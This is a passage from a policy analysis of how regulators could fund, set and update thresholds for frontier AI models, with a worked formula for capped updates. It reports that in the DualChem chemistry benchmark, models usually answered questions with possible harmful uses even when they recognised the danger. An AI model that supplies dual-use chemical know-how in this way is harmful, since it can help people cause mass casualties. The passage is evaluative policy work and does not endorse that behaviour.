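That leaves nothing for computing power, contractors, managers or support staff. IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations, and about $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI plan. The larger figure includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring new models.

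Setting a threshold wouldn't require the full $84 million, part of which pays for work on international standards and on sharing information with industry. A small team could probably maintain a compute threshold if it had the power to demand figures from developers. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities is much harder to maintain, partly because testers may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check a result.

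The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the limited version, and Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Money alone wouldn't solve the centre's problems. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director.

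The centre's newest chemistry test is a better indication of what it can do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI built with the centre. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience in building evaluations. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best scored about 67%.

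DualChem is useful, partly because Scale has kept the data private so that developers can't train models on it. But the partnership took 20 months to produce this first test, which covers one field. A score of 67% also doesn't indicate whether a law should cover a model, so someone still has to decide which score is dangerous and whether a model's refusals should count in its favour. Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

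Working with a company lets a small agency do more, but it also makes the agency dependent on the industry. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. This doesn't mean the test is biased, but an agency that used such a test to decide which companies the law covers would need its own experts to check it independently.

### Capacity in the EU and California

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is larger than CAISSI. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research funding, innovation and the rest of the AI Act. That year the Commission also sought bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. The office can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Act lets it demand documents from a provider and test a model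 itself if the documents aren't enough. On paper, the office is therefore much better placed than CAISSI to gather the evidence for a new threshold.

California's Department of Technology has a smaller task but fewer tools. It mainly runs and oversees the state government's computer systems. SB 53 gives it no power to demand developers' training records, and their incident reports go to a different office. The department doesn't appear to have published the staff or budget for its yearly assessment of the definitions. It can ask academics and companies for help, as it did through its public comment form.

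That may be enough for advising legislators on a compute threshold, since much of the evidence is public. It would be a weak basis for giving the department the final decision, especially over a capability test. If California wanted to delegate the decision, it would do better to build up a specialist office first, or to let the department see the confidential reports that developers already send to the state.

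### Safeguards for an updating power

Arnold and Bernardo, in comments published through the Institute for Law & AI, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They recognise three objections: that changes will surprise companies, that agencies will overreach, and that state agencies lack the capacity to update well. They propose safeguards for each.

| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What it leaves |
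|---|---|---|
| Reviews on a fixed schedule | Companies can't plan for changes | They know when a change may come but not how large it will be |
| Set procedures, with notice and public comment | Changes come without warning or explanation | Well-funded companies are likely to submit the most detailed comments |
| A purpose clause that limits what the agency may cover | The agency will extend the law to ordinary AI | Vague purposes still leave the agency a wide choice |
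| Required data and criteria | The number will be arbitrary | The agency can still weigh the criteria as it likes |
| A competent updater with enough staff and expert advice | The agency doesn't know enough | Legislators must keep paying for it |

Their sample purpose clause would limit updates to models that are the most advanced to date in at least one domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This limit is sensible because it would rule out ordinary chatbots but still let an agency reach a small, specialised model that could help someone make a weapon. SB 1047's cost floor would have excluded such a model. They are wrong, though, that SB 1047's final draft allowed no updates apart from an inflation adjustment, since it required an agency to reset the compute thresholds every year.

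They recommend predictable reviews, but also an agency with the capacity to make quick updates between reviews when necessary. These recommendations conflict because a company can't rely on the review schedule if the agency can change the threshold at other times. Congress or a state could reconcile the two by allowing an unscheduled change only after a specific finding, such as a test showing that models below the threshold can help make a biological weapon. The change would then expire unless the agency confirmed it at the next regular review.

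Limiting the size of each change is another way to constrain an agency's options, and it answers the planning and overreach objections quite well. It can also recreate the problem that updating is meant to solve. If training becomes g times more efficient each year and an agency may lower the threshold by at most a factor of c, then after t years the threshold will be too high by a factor of:

(g / c)^t

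Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the statute lets the agency cut the threshold by at most a factor of c each year. With g = 3 and c = 2, the threshold lags efficiency gains by a factor of 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 after five years, even if the agency makes the largest permitted cut every time. With g = 1.9 there is no gap, because the agency can cut faster than efficiency improves. Published estimates of g run from 1.8 to 5.3, so an agency limited to a cap of two might not keep up. A cap of five would be safer but would give developers much less certainty.

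Arnold and Bernardo also suggest ways to narrow a law without changing the threshold. An exemption process could release a model from some duties if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. Lighter duties for smaller developers would reduce the harm of covering them by mistake. Both measures would make each update less consequential, and may make legislators more willing to allow updates.

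The three objections leave out pressure from a president, a governor or a regulated company, and the safeguards address it only indirectly. A fixed schedule makes it harder to suppress a review, and required criteria make a politically motivated threshold harder to defend in court. But even a competent agency can lose its director or stop publishing. A legislature worried about this could give the agency's head a fixed term and require the agency to publish its evidence, or a summary where the details are dangerous, before any change takes effect. It could also adopt the EU's arrangement, which lets legislators veto a new threshold but doesn't require them to approve it.
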